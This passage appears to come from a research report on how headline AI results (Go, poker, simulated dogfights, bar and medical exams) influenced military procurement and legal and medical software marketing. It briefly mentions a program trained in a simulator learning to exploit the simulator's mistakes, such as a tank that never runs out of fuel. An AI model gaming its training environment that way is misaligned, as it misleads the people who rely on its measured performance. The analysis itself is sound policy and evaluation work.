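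In August 2016 the commission's Joint Staff Department wrote in a Communist Party journal that AlphaGo had shown AI's "tremendous potential" in command, planning and decision support. A June 2017 commentary in the PLA newspaper *PLA Daily* compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander facing a mighty army. Other PLA writers hoped to train officers against AI opponents that would surprise them as AlphaGo had surprised Go masters.

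Some of this writing credited the program with something like a commander's skill. Crediting the method behind the program is more defensible. *Where does AlphaGo go?* (2016) stated that programs like AlphaGo had an architecture for complex problems far beyond Go. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, called the program itself "narrow", meaning built for one task, but likewise expected its techniques to spread. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, did use them to master chess and the Japanese game shogi, but those games share the features of Go that make the method work.

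### What Go has that war lacks

AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win from a given position. It then searched through possible continuations, which it could do because it knew exactly what each move would lead to. If s is a position, a is a move and f(s, a) is the position after that move, then the value of s to the player whose turn it is satisfies

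v(s) = max_a [ −v(f(s, a)) ].

The player picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off, assuming the opponent will do the same. At the end of the game, the rules set v to 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the program can play millions of games against itself and score every one correctly.

A commander has none of these advantages. Scouts and satellites show only part of s, and the enemy hides some things and fakes others. Nobody knows f, because the outcome of an attack depends on weather, morale, supplies and luck. Both sides move at once, and either can break rules the other expected it to follow. People can dispute even the final score, since losing 500 soldiers to take a town may be a victory or a blunder depending on what the government wanted from the war.

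A military simulator can stand in for f, but its errors build up. If a simulator predicts each exchange between two forces correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 exchanges in a sequence right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A program that trains in a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, such as a tank that never runs out of fuel.

Some Chinese writers later extended the analogy to newer achievements. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. One argument in them was that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders because it had outscored 90% of candidates on the American bar exam and 99% on a biology olympiad. Another was that AI could predict future wars without learning from past ones, just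 as AlphaZero had beaten AlphaGo without learning from human games.

The AlphaZero argument is backwards. AlphaZero could do without human games because it had the exact rules and could generate as many correct results as it needed. Without a correct simulator of war, a program has to rely more on human experience. The exam argument is the clearest example of credit transfer in the Chinese material, and it does not address whether people who do well on the bar exam also command troops well.

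### Doubts inside the PLA

Chinese officers have raised most of these objections themselves. Kania found PLA researchers warning as early as 2016 and 2017 that they lacked data even on their own forces, let alone an enemy's. Many researchers still thought the "art of command" would resist automation. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, of which 59 discuss obstacles, including untrustworthy systems, poor military data and weak testing. Takagi's articles from 2023 contain similar warnings, and Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well but hopes AI will create new forms of war in which old problems no longer matter.

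Hu Xiaofeng's doubts deserve particular attention because Hu designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. After AlphaGo, Hu worked on adding AI to war games and on software to assist commanders. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (January 2025), Rong and Hu expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with humans, to disrupt war more than mechanization had. But they argued that it was fundamentally unable to grasp war's practical side.

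Official statements that human commanders have the final say over AI have also become more common. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched *PLA Daily* for articles making this point and counted 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles on AI of any kind grew almost as fast, from 967 to 2,513, so much of the increase reflects more writing about AI. What the PLA publishes may also differ from what its officers believe. But some articles warn specifically of a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on narrow data does well in an evaluation and badly elsewhere.

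### From seminars to contracts

The PLA was already working on AI for commanders before AlphaGo. Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology had been trying to automate parts of the command system since 2006. The team had reportedly finished a new version and supplied it to some units by December 2015, three months before the match. Kania also found that PLA researchers had closely studied Deep Green, an American research programme from the 2000s that aimed to generate and compare options for a commander during battle.

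AlphaGo had a more visible influence on war games. In September 2017 the AI system Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one at a national war-gaming event at the PLA's National Defence University. China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting*, also by Kania, describes AlphaGo as an inspiration for this work and lists further AI wins, three to one that December and six to two by another program in April 2018. The organizers started with fairly simple land battles and planned to move on to naval, air and cyber warfare. A war game is closer to war than Go is, but its designers still write the rules and keep the score. Kania warned that moving from these contests to actual combat would be hard.

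The best public evidence of what the PLA wants to buy comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked companies for software to predict political events, allocate resources and set military objectives. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Another specified support for deep reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that AlphaGo used. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments.

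A request for proposals doesn't show that the PLA bought anything. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University where Probasco and colleagues work, has separately studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. These notices record purchases, but not the reasons for them. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA sees decision software as a way to make up for weak officers, a motive unrelated to games. Fear of a rival is another possible motive. According to CSET, Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes on the basis of outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares their worries to the "missile gap" of the Cold War.

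AlphaGo clearly influenced what Chinese officers wrote and the contests they held, but its influence on purchases is much harder to show. This is because work on command software started ten years before the match, and the requests that Probasco and colleagues collected came at least six years after it.

### Libratus and the US Army

Poker is a better model of war than Go because players can't see each other's cards. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It finished about $1.77 million ahead in chips.

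In Go, the best move depends only on the position, but in poker it also depends on what the player would have done with other cards, because the opponent is trying to work out the player's hidden hand. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 on the last round, with either a certain winner or a worthless hand. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs less often than that, the opponent can safely fold, and if the player bluffs more often, the opponent can profit by calling. A general who threatens a landing on one beach while preparing to attack another faces a similar problem, since an enemy who knows the general never bluffs can move every defender to the threatened beach.

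Libratus first calculated a rough strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. During play it calculated a finer strategy for the situation it was in, and overnight it filled gaps in its strategy that its opponents had been probing. The goal was an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one player wins exactly what the other loses, such a strategy at least breaks even on average if the players keep swapping seats, even against an opponent who knows it in advance.

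That guarantee doesn't carry over to most wars. Both sides can lose a war, and allies or neutral countries can change its course. A hold'em player who has just looked at two cards knows that the opponent has one of 1,225 possible pairs, but a commander has no complete list of what the enemy might have. Luck could also even out over the 120,000 hands Libratus played, while a government may fight a particular war only once. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, point out that even a simulated war differs from Texas hold'em in other ways. The sides start with unequal forces, the randomness is closer to that of real combat, and the decisions carry higher risks.

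After the poker match, Sandholm founded Strategy Robot to adapt the laboratory's methods for government use, including war games and military planning. In August 2018 the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, in support of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology.

This is a stronger case for transfer than Watson at MD Anderson. The company had the people and methods behind the famous result, and it was applying them to simulations, where an analyst can write down the players, their options and their payoffs. The main risk is that the analyst gets these wrong, because an equilibrium for a badly specified war game may be a bad plan for the war. The contract came 19 months after the match, so the victory may have helped Sandholm get a hearing, but the Army may equally have relied on many years of published research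 on game theory.

The public knows very little about the results. The Army does not appear to have released any comparison of plans made with and without the software. The contract's $10 million ceiling does not show how much the Army spent or whether planners found the software useful.

### A simulated dogfight, then a real aircraft

In August 2020 a program by the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, organised the contest, AlphaDogfight, which was named after AlphaGo. The simulation gave the program important advantages. The program received exact information about the other aircraft's position and movement, and it could make head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't feel the aircraft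 turn.

DARPA had planned the contest as a preliminary to a longer research programme, Air Combat Evolution, and did not treat the score as a reason to put the program into service. The research included separate studies of how far pilots trust an automated aircraft. In December 2022 AI programs began to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones. In September 2023 the aircraft flew against an F-16 flown by a human.

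The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That suggests much work remained after the simulated victory, although engineers would have needed many changes just to connect the programs to the aircraft. The safety pilots never had to use their override during the dogfights. DARPA didn't disclose who won them, so outsiders cannot compare the five-to-nil score in simulation with performance in the air.

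DARPA was right to treat the headline result as a reason for further tests. More than three years passed between the simulation and the dogfight in a real aircraft, which let engineers find problems while a pilot could still take the controls.

### Buying general models

The largest recent purchases involve models that were not built for military use. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own, for military and administrative uses. The $200 million was a ceiling here too, and the department initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, which had received its contract in June.

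xAI's contract looks most like a purchase that followed a headline. On 9 July the company launched Grok 4 and advertised its benchmark scores, including about 50% on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Five days later it announced "Grok for Government", which offered the new model to public agencies, and the Pentagon announced its contract on the same day.

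Grok 4's published scores cannot have started the negotiations, because five days is far too short to negotiate a purchase of this size. Glenn Parham, who worked on AI at the Pentagon until March 2025, said that nobody there had discussed xAI before he left. The talks probably began in the spring, when xAI was already advertising high scores for an earlier model and its owner, Elon Musk, was working in the Trump administration. The earlier scores or Musk's position could have helped, as could a wish to have several competing suppliers. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department to explain its choice, partly because Grok had published antisemitic posts days before the announcement.

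The department's announcement cited no benchmark scores. The department gave all four companies the same ceiling, although their models scored differently, so their exact ranking probably mattered little. High scores may still have helped a company get onto the list, but outsiders can't tell without the department's internal evaluations.

### The 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January. It was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation issued that day, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes for defence contractors. In the strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for suppliers to make the latest models available to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary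 procurement criterion" for models.

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports this as a requirement that the newest models reach the forces within 30 days. Hegseth's wording is somewhat weaker, because he asked for a schedule that "enables" such deployment. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) likewise describes it as a demand on what suppliers must be able to do. Even so, a company can meet the criterion by delivering quickly, whether or not its model is good at military work.

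Hegseth justified the rule by saying that commercial models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day" and that the forces could not work with models that were months or years old. The rule does not mention benchmark scores, but this reasoning is a general form of credit transfer, in which a model's public release and general progress count as reasons to expect better military performance. The expectation may well be right on average, since a model that writes better code and summarizes documents more accurately will probably also do so for the armed forces. But an average improvement can hide a decline at a particular task, such as reading a damaged radio transcript or refusing to guess at coordinates.

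#### What testing remains

Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department had to eliminate where they slowed experiments and deployment. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive requirements that do not come from statute. It cannot waive tests required by Congress, including operational tests of major weapons programmes. But chatbots and planning assistants usually fall outside those programmes, and many of their safeguards are department policy, which the board can waive.

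The strategy still calls for some testing, through continuous experiments in the field with feedback from users within days. It also requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to set criteria for "robust experimentation". Seven leading projects, including one on AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, had to report progress every month and give a first demonstration with their intended users within six months. The office had to measure how quickly projects deployed systems, how much people used them and how they affected missions. The only benchmarks Hegseth ordered for choosing models concerned "objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning.

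Some of this could produce better evidence than a laboratory test. A logistics officer who tries a model on real supply requests is running something close to a point-of-use test, if somebody records the errors and compares the results with the old method. Usage figures are a poor substitute because people may keep using a quick, fluent tool without noticing its mistakes.

Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how rare and how serious the errors are. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 uses, a trial of 100 uses has a 90% chance of missing it. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 uses without such a mistake. The department wants to give three million people access to AI models, so it could collect 3,000 uses quickly. Checking them would take much longer, and nobody may ever find out what the right answer was for a campaign plan.

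#### Speed and its critics

Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a system does what people intend. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added that the department had historically not used AI to its full potential. Delay does have drawbacks. If a thorough test takes a year, the forces may always be using a model that its maker has already replaced, while an adversary learns from a newer one. A month of checks may be plenty for drafting routine letters or searching regulations.

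The argument is much weaker for choosing targets or warning of an attack. A faster system is no advantage if it makes officers act sooner on a false alarm, and they may not get a chance to learn from the mistake. Hegseth had already cut the office that oversees the department's operational testing to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader in May 2025. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that this would damage oversight. Frequent updates also require more testing, because a test of one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

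The race argument also assumes that China is deploying AI without such worries. Bresnick found that Chinese experts worried that untrustworthy systems would kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a conflict, and that their military's testing was not robust enough. Those concerns suggest that an army can fall behind by adopting unreliable systems as well as by adopting AI late, though they don't show that the PLA will slow down.

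In April 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* announced plans for the Air Force and Space Force that directly followed the strategy. Hegseth had also ordered contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a model, and in February his department had a dispute with Anthropic, which would not lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

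According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committees both included provisions in their versions of the 2026 defence bill for teams to assess and oversee AI models. Such a team will need military test cases ready before a model comes out if it is to affect the model's first use under the 30-day rule.

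## Exam passes in the marketing of legal and medical products

To buyers of legal and medical software, an exam pass looks like much better evidence than a win at Go or poker, because the exam covers their own field. Partners in a law firm have all passed a bar exam, remember how hard it was, and would not hire a lawyer who had failed it. Sellers have therefore had good reason to advertise exam results.

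### What a pass means for a person

A professional licence requires more than passing an exam. An American lawyer normally also needs a law degree and a character check, and most states require a separate ethics exam. A British family doctor (GP) spends several years at medical school and then at least five more in supervised posts. Clients and patients can sue a qualified lawyer or doctor, and a regulator can take away their licence.

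Examiners can leave a lot out of a legal or medical exam because candidates must also train under supervision and take personal liability for their work. They don't need to check whether a trainee GP can tell that a patient is frightened, because supervisors will have seen the trainee with hundreds of patients. An AI system's score comes without that training, supervision or liability. If the system makes a mistake, the lawyer or hospital that used it usually has to answer for it.

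The gap is smaller in law than in medicine. Most American states let new lawyers practise on their own on admission, so the bar exam is often the last check on their competence. But Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gives reasons to doubt that the exam measures competence well, even in people. It covers general legal principles rather than any one state's law, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike a lawyer's daily tasks. A model that has learned from an enormous amount of text is also, in effect, taking the exam with the books open, which human candidates can't do.

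### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The Uniform Bar Exam, which most states use, is scored out of 400 points, half from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer practical tasks. The ABA Journal reported that GPT-4 scored 297, while OpenAI gave the score as 298. Both figures are well above Arizona's pass mark of 273, which the ABA Journal described as high.

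Two law professors, Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, ran the test with two employees of the legal software company Casetext and published the results as *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). Casetext was helping to test a model it used in its own product. It had just launched an AI legal assistant called CoCounsel, and LawSites' *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reports that the company then confirmed CoCounsel ran on GPT-4.

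OpenAI thanked Casetext in its technical report, and Casetext openly used the connection as a selling point. In *Study on Impressive UBE Score by GPT-4*, the company said it could offer "particular insight" because two of its team had co-written the exam study, and it listed the newspapers and television shows that had covered the result. A promotional item, Legaltech Monitor's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023), combined the exam pass with praise for the model from Pablo Arredondo, Casetext's co-founder and a co-author of the study. Arredondo told LawSites that GPT-4 heralded "nothing short of a new age in the practice of law".

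Katz's university, Illinois Tech, made the boldest claim. Its *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) called the result proof that AI can perform "complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". But Katz told Wilkins, in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, that the exam itself hardly mattered. He saw the result as a way to show people that the model could do some of the tasks lawyers do.

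Casetext also had more relevant evidence than the exam. It said that before the launch, more than 400 lawyers had used CoCounsel a total of about 50,000 times in their daily work. This was much closer to a point-of-use test, because the lawyers were using the whole product on their own documents. But these figures don't show how often the product made errors, which a buyer also needs to know.

In June 2023 Thomson Reuters agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million. Based on the timing, the exam could have influenced the deal, but Thomson Reuters had plenty of other reasons, since it was buying a working product with thousands of customers.

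### Which test-takers did GPT-4 beat?

A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower, so it depends on the group as well as the score. The organization that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not document how it calculated its own. Martínez found that OpenAI's figure, the 90th percentile, roughly matches an unofficial conversion based on the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois.

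Comparing GPT-4 with February candidates makes its bar exam score look better. Most people take the exam in July, and many of those who take it in February have already failed it. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez kept GPT-4's score at 298 and changed only the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
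|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois score charts. For the other two, Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 287.6. Martínez estimated its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate, using

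σ = (x − μ) / z,

where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations between them that would produce the observed failure rate.

The last row follows from the third by simple arithmetic. Let F(s) be the share of first-timers who score below s. Since 270 is the most common pass mark, the share of successful candidates whom GPT-4 beat is

[F(298) − F(270)] / [1 − F(270)] = (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45.

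In a group of 100 first-timers, GPT-4 beats 62, but 31 of those failed the exam. It beats only 31 of the 69 who passed. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, which is its figure for a score of 300.)

The last row is the most relevant to law firms, because they only hire people who passed. If a firm wants software to draft documents, the written answers also matter more than the multiple choice, and on those GPT-4 beat only about 15 in 100 of the people who passed. OpenAI's other results also suggested a weakness in writing. GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature.

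The written score is also less reliable than the multiple-choice score. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original study. But some of the study's authors had graded the written answers themselves, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from Maryland, but the scores those answers had received are unknown. At first, the graders also knew which answers were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers later graded some samples blind.

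GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given a detailed prompt with worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. So a lawyer who types a quick question into a product may get worse answers than a headline based on careful prompting suggests, although a good product can supply the careful prompt itself.

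GPT-4 probably did pass the exam, as advertised. Its total would fall to Arizona's pass mark only if the graders had overestimated its written score of 140 by 25 points. "Top 10%" was still a misleading description of the result, although Martínez's estimates depend on the bell-curve assumption and on score charts from before Illinois adopted the uniform exam.

### Babylon's exam claim

Babylon Health, a London company founded in 2013, sold video appointments with doctors and an app that asked users about their symptoms. In late June 2018 it announced that its AI gave health advice "on-par with practicing clinicians". According to the announcement, the AI had scored 81% on questions from the exam that trainee GPs must pass, against an average pass mark of 72% (London Loves Business, *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors in global healthcare first*, 2018). Babylon's founder,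 Ali Parsa, said it was incredible for a machine to pass "with flying colours in its first go" (Digital Health, *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’*, 2018).

The claims in the company's own paper were much more cautious. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system on 15 cases based on the exam's knowledge test and 36 based on its clinical skills test. The system's top three suggestions included the right condition in 13 of the knowledge cases (86.7%) and 27 of the clinical skills cases (75.0%). Those percentages average 81%, which is probably the source of the headline figure. Counting all 51 cases equally gives 40 right, or 78%. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 88%, so Babylon could not rule out that its system was below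 the pass mark.

Razzaki and colleagues tested the system only on the parts of the exam about taking a history and reaching a diagnosis, and wrote that the result did not show it could pass the whole exam. They left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses, which the system did not handle. The version they tested had not yet been released to patients using Babylon's app.

On 30 cases from an earlier study, the system named the right condition first in 70.0%, behind the doctors' average of 75.3%. When the top three suggestions counted, the system led by 96.7% to 90.3%. Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, pointed out that human exam candidates presumably had to give one correct answer, although naming three possible conditions can help a doctor decide which tests to order.

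#### The test against seven doctors

Babylon acknowledged in its announcement that doctors see a wider range of illnesses than an exam covers, and presented results from a second test. GPs acted as patients in 100 invented cases, and the system and seven doctors tried to diagnose them. The system's list of suggestions included the right condition 80.0% of the time, against an average of 83.9% for the doctors. A judge rated its advice on how urgently to seek care as safe in 97.0% of cases, against 93.1% for the doctors.

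This was better evidence than the exam questions, because the system had to ask for the information it needed. But the "patients" were doctors, some of them Babylon employees, and may have described symptoms more clearly than a sick person would. Coiera also noted that one of the seven doctors did much worse than the rest, and that the other six, on average, beat the system on every measure of diagnosis. The gap was only about 0.3 percentage points on one measure, the share of suggested conditions that were correct, and nobody had tested whether any of the differences were statistically significant.

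Babylon also advertised 98% accuracy on the conditions GPs see most often. Razzaki and colleagues got this figure by reweighting the same 100 cases according to how common each condition is. They warned that a few cases then largely determine the result. One doctor's score fell to 52% after the reweighting, mainly because the doctor had missed one very common condition.

#### The Royal College's reply

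Babylon had presented its results at the Royal College of Physicians, but the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) sets the exam, and it objected at once. In HTN's *Apps and algorithms may ‘support but will never replace’ GPs, says RCGP* (2018), the RCGP's vice-chair, Martin Marshall, called the comparison with human candidates "dubious" because Babylon had used revision material that might not match the real exam's range or standard. He added that the exam has three elements and also tests whether doctors can make evidence-based decisions and communicate well with patients. The third element was an assessment of trainees at work, which written questions cannot replace.

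Marshall's statement that no app "will be able to do what a GP does" was weaker. It was a prediction about all future software, and the exam results could support neither it nor Babylon's claims. The College was also in a dispute with Babylon over the patients and money that Babylon's service was drawing away from ordinary practices, but its objection to the revision questions was sound regardless of its motives.

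In November, Coiera and two colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* that Babylon's study offered no convincing evidence that its system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse. Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied that the company had never meant to claim superiority over doctors in natural settings and was working on a larger study in real conditions. Digital Health published Babylon's full answer in *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018).

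That describes the paper fairly, but not the marketing. According to Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs*, Parsa said the results showed that anyone could have free health advice "on par with top-rated practising clinicians". The company gave investors a more careful version in 2021. Its wording, reproduced in DOTmed's *Babylon completes $4.2 billion merger with Alkuri Global*, included the doctors' higher average alongside Babylon's and specified "selective test conditions".

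### Did the exam win contracts?

Babylon had important customers before the announcement, so the exam claim cannot have helped it win them. *RCGP bans Babylon from sponsoring annual conference* (Rimmer, 2017) reports that its GP at Hand service was already offering appointments to National Health Service (NHS) patients in London. The company had also launched in Rwanda in 2016, taken part in an NHS telephone-triage pilot, and made an agreement with the Chinese company Tencent in April 2018.

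On 2 August, five weeks after the claim, the insurer Prudential (2018) announced an exclusive agreement to offer Babylon's technology across Asia. Prudential had probably been considering Babylon for months. Pru Life UK's *Prudential and Babylon join forces to pioneer AI-powered digital health services* includes a statement from Babylon's side that mentions "a lengthy search". The publicity may still have made the deal easier to close.

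The next large NHS agreement came in January 2020, when Babylon and the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust announced a ten-year partnership to build an app connecting patients with GPs and hospitals. The trust awarded the £4.2 million contract without advertising it first (Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust, 2021). In the copy of the notice at Stotles' *Digital Partnering*, the trust gives the reason as "competition being absent for technical reasons". That could reflect a high opinion of Babylon's AI, but it doesn't show where the opinion came from.

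Political support is at least as good an explanation for Babylon's success with the NHS. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in summer 2018, used GP at Hand and praised it publicly. Digital Health's *Babylon looks to sell UK business amid bankruptcy fears* attributes the company's NHS contracts partly to Hancock's promotion. NHS For Sale, which campaigns against private companies in the NHS, reports in its profile *Babylon Health* that Babylon executives met ministers 17 times between 2015 and 2022.

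One hospital trust, the Royal Berkshire, tried the technology before committing itself. In 2020 it took a 12-month contract for a Babylon tool that advised people whether they needed to come to the emergency department. The trust found no significant fall in attendances and did not renew the contract. The exam questions could not have predicted this because they tested whether the software could name a disease, not whether worried people would follow its advice to stay at home.

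Powell (2026) reports in *Deceptive Stories About Scale* that only 5,000 of Wolverhampton's roughly 300,000 people signed up. Babylon ended the partnership in August 2022, eight years early, and collapsed a year later. Davies (2023) reports in *Online healthcare company Babylon places two units into administration* that the American company eMed bought the clinical business, including GP at Hand and its 100,000 NHS patients.

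Babylon's collapse is poor evidence about its software, although it is sometimes described as the exposure of a fake robot doctor. The company had expanded quickly in the United States and was losing money on its British patients, who booked more appointments than average because they could get one within hours. Those problems could have bankrupted a company with an excellent diagnostic system.

### Licensing exams for language models

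By early 2023 ChatGPT was scoring close to the pass mark on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Later that year Google's Med-PaLM 2 exceeded Babylon's 81% with a score of 86.5% on MedQA, a benchmark of similar multiple-choice questions. Google Cloud cited the model's MedQA results when it offered the model to selected health-care customers, saying it performed at the level of an expert test-taker. Google also asked doctors to compare the model's longer answers with answers by other doctors, which was closer to medical work than multiple choice but still involved no patients.

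When the start-up Hippocratic AI launched in May 2023, it advertised that its model had beaten GPT-4 on 105 of 114 health-care exams and certifications. But the company planned to sell software that talks to patients, for instance to remind them about medicines, and a written exam doesn't test whether a patient understands a spoken explanation. By 2025 Hippocratic had better evidence. It reported that more than 6,000 American clinicians had tested its system in about 307,000 simulated calls. The company ran the study itself, and clinicians are easier to talk to than most patients, but the study did test the product on the task it was built for.

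### What sellers offered in 2025 and 2026

Some sellers still put exam results first in their marketing. In August 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for doctors, announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. It also emphasized how many doctors used the tool and its access to leading medical journals. Access to good sources matters for a search tool, but neither that access nor the number of users shows how often the tool's answers are right.

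"PhD-level" became a common description of general models in the same year. Sam Altman of OpenAI compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert. Elon Musk called Grok 4 better than PhD level in every academic subject, days before xAI offered the model to government agencies. But a doctorate is evidence of several years' research on one narrow subject, and a PhD in chemistry does not qualify a person to prescribe drugs.

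OpenAI did offer medical evidence with GPT-5, reporting results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with marking criteria that 262 doctors helped to write. When it launched a version of ChatGPT for hospitals in January 2026, it also cited a study of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics. A hospital in Boston would still have to ask whether it would see the same benefit, but that question is much narrower than whether an exam score predicts performance in a clinic.

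Companies that sell legal software have also begun submitting it to tests that resemble ordinary legal work. Harvey, which sells AI to large law firms, and Thomson Reuters, which by then owned CoCounsel, both entered products in an independent comparison that the testing company Vals AI published in February 2025. Lawyers did the same tasks. Harvey's product beat the lawyers at answering questions about documents but lost to them at marking up changes to contracts. A firm can use a mixed result like that to decide which jobs to give the software.

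None of these medical or legal offers relied on olympiad medals or mathematical proofs. The closest case is xAI's offer to governments, which came just after it publicized its results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test whose largest subject is mathematics. These examples are too few to show that sellers never use mathematical results to market medical or legal products. But a seller with a medical or legal score to advertise has little need for a mathematical one, and mathematical results may influence buyers more through a model's general reputation than through product pages.

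### Exams as a first screen

Sellers can reasonably say that an exam is only a first screen. It is cheap, covers a lot of material, and can be given in the same form to every product. It can also rule out a weak product. Martínez puts GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, at about the 1st percentile of July bar candidates, and a law firm that rejected it because of that score would probably have been right.

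An exam's usefulness for screening products depends on how many bad ones fail it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 of 20 products are good enough for a hospital, and that all 8 pass an exam along with 4 of the others. A product that passes then has a 67% chance of being good enough, up from 40%. If models improve at exams until all 20 products pass, the chance falls back to 40%. This is roughly what has happened with licensing exams, which leading models now pass easily. A pass was informative in 2023, but it no longer helps a buyer choose between products built on those models.

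Screening products by exam can also reject useful tools. The kidney alerts that DeepMind built for the Royal Free would have failed any medical exam, because the software only applied one formula to one kind of blood test, which was all the hospital needed.

The defence is strongest for sellers who then show how the product performs on the buyer's own tasks, as Casetext began to do with its 400 lawyers. It is weak for Babylon's 2018 announcement, because although Babylon added a second test, it told the public that its advice was on par with doctors' before doing the study in real conditions that it called for in its own paper.

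## Experiments on how people generalize from one AI success

AI sellers advertise exam passes because they expect buyers to infer other abilities from them. Several research groups have studied such inferences by showing people how an AI did on one task and asking how they expected it to do on another. How far people generalize depends on what they see. One correct answer rarely changes their expectations about an unrelated question, but people who judge an AI by its scores on whole topics tend to assume it has a single, broad intelligence.

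### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this kind of inference a name and a notation. Let f be a language model, x a question it has not yet answered and x′ a question it has. A person's belief that the model will get x right is b(x | f), a number between 0 and 1. After the person sees the model's answer to x′, the belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The *human generalization function* is the rule that produces this new belief, and the change is

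Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

If a person gives a model a 60% chance of answering a chemistry question correctly, then raises that estimate to 70% after seeing it answer a physics question correctly, the change in her estimate (Δ) is 0.10.

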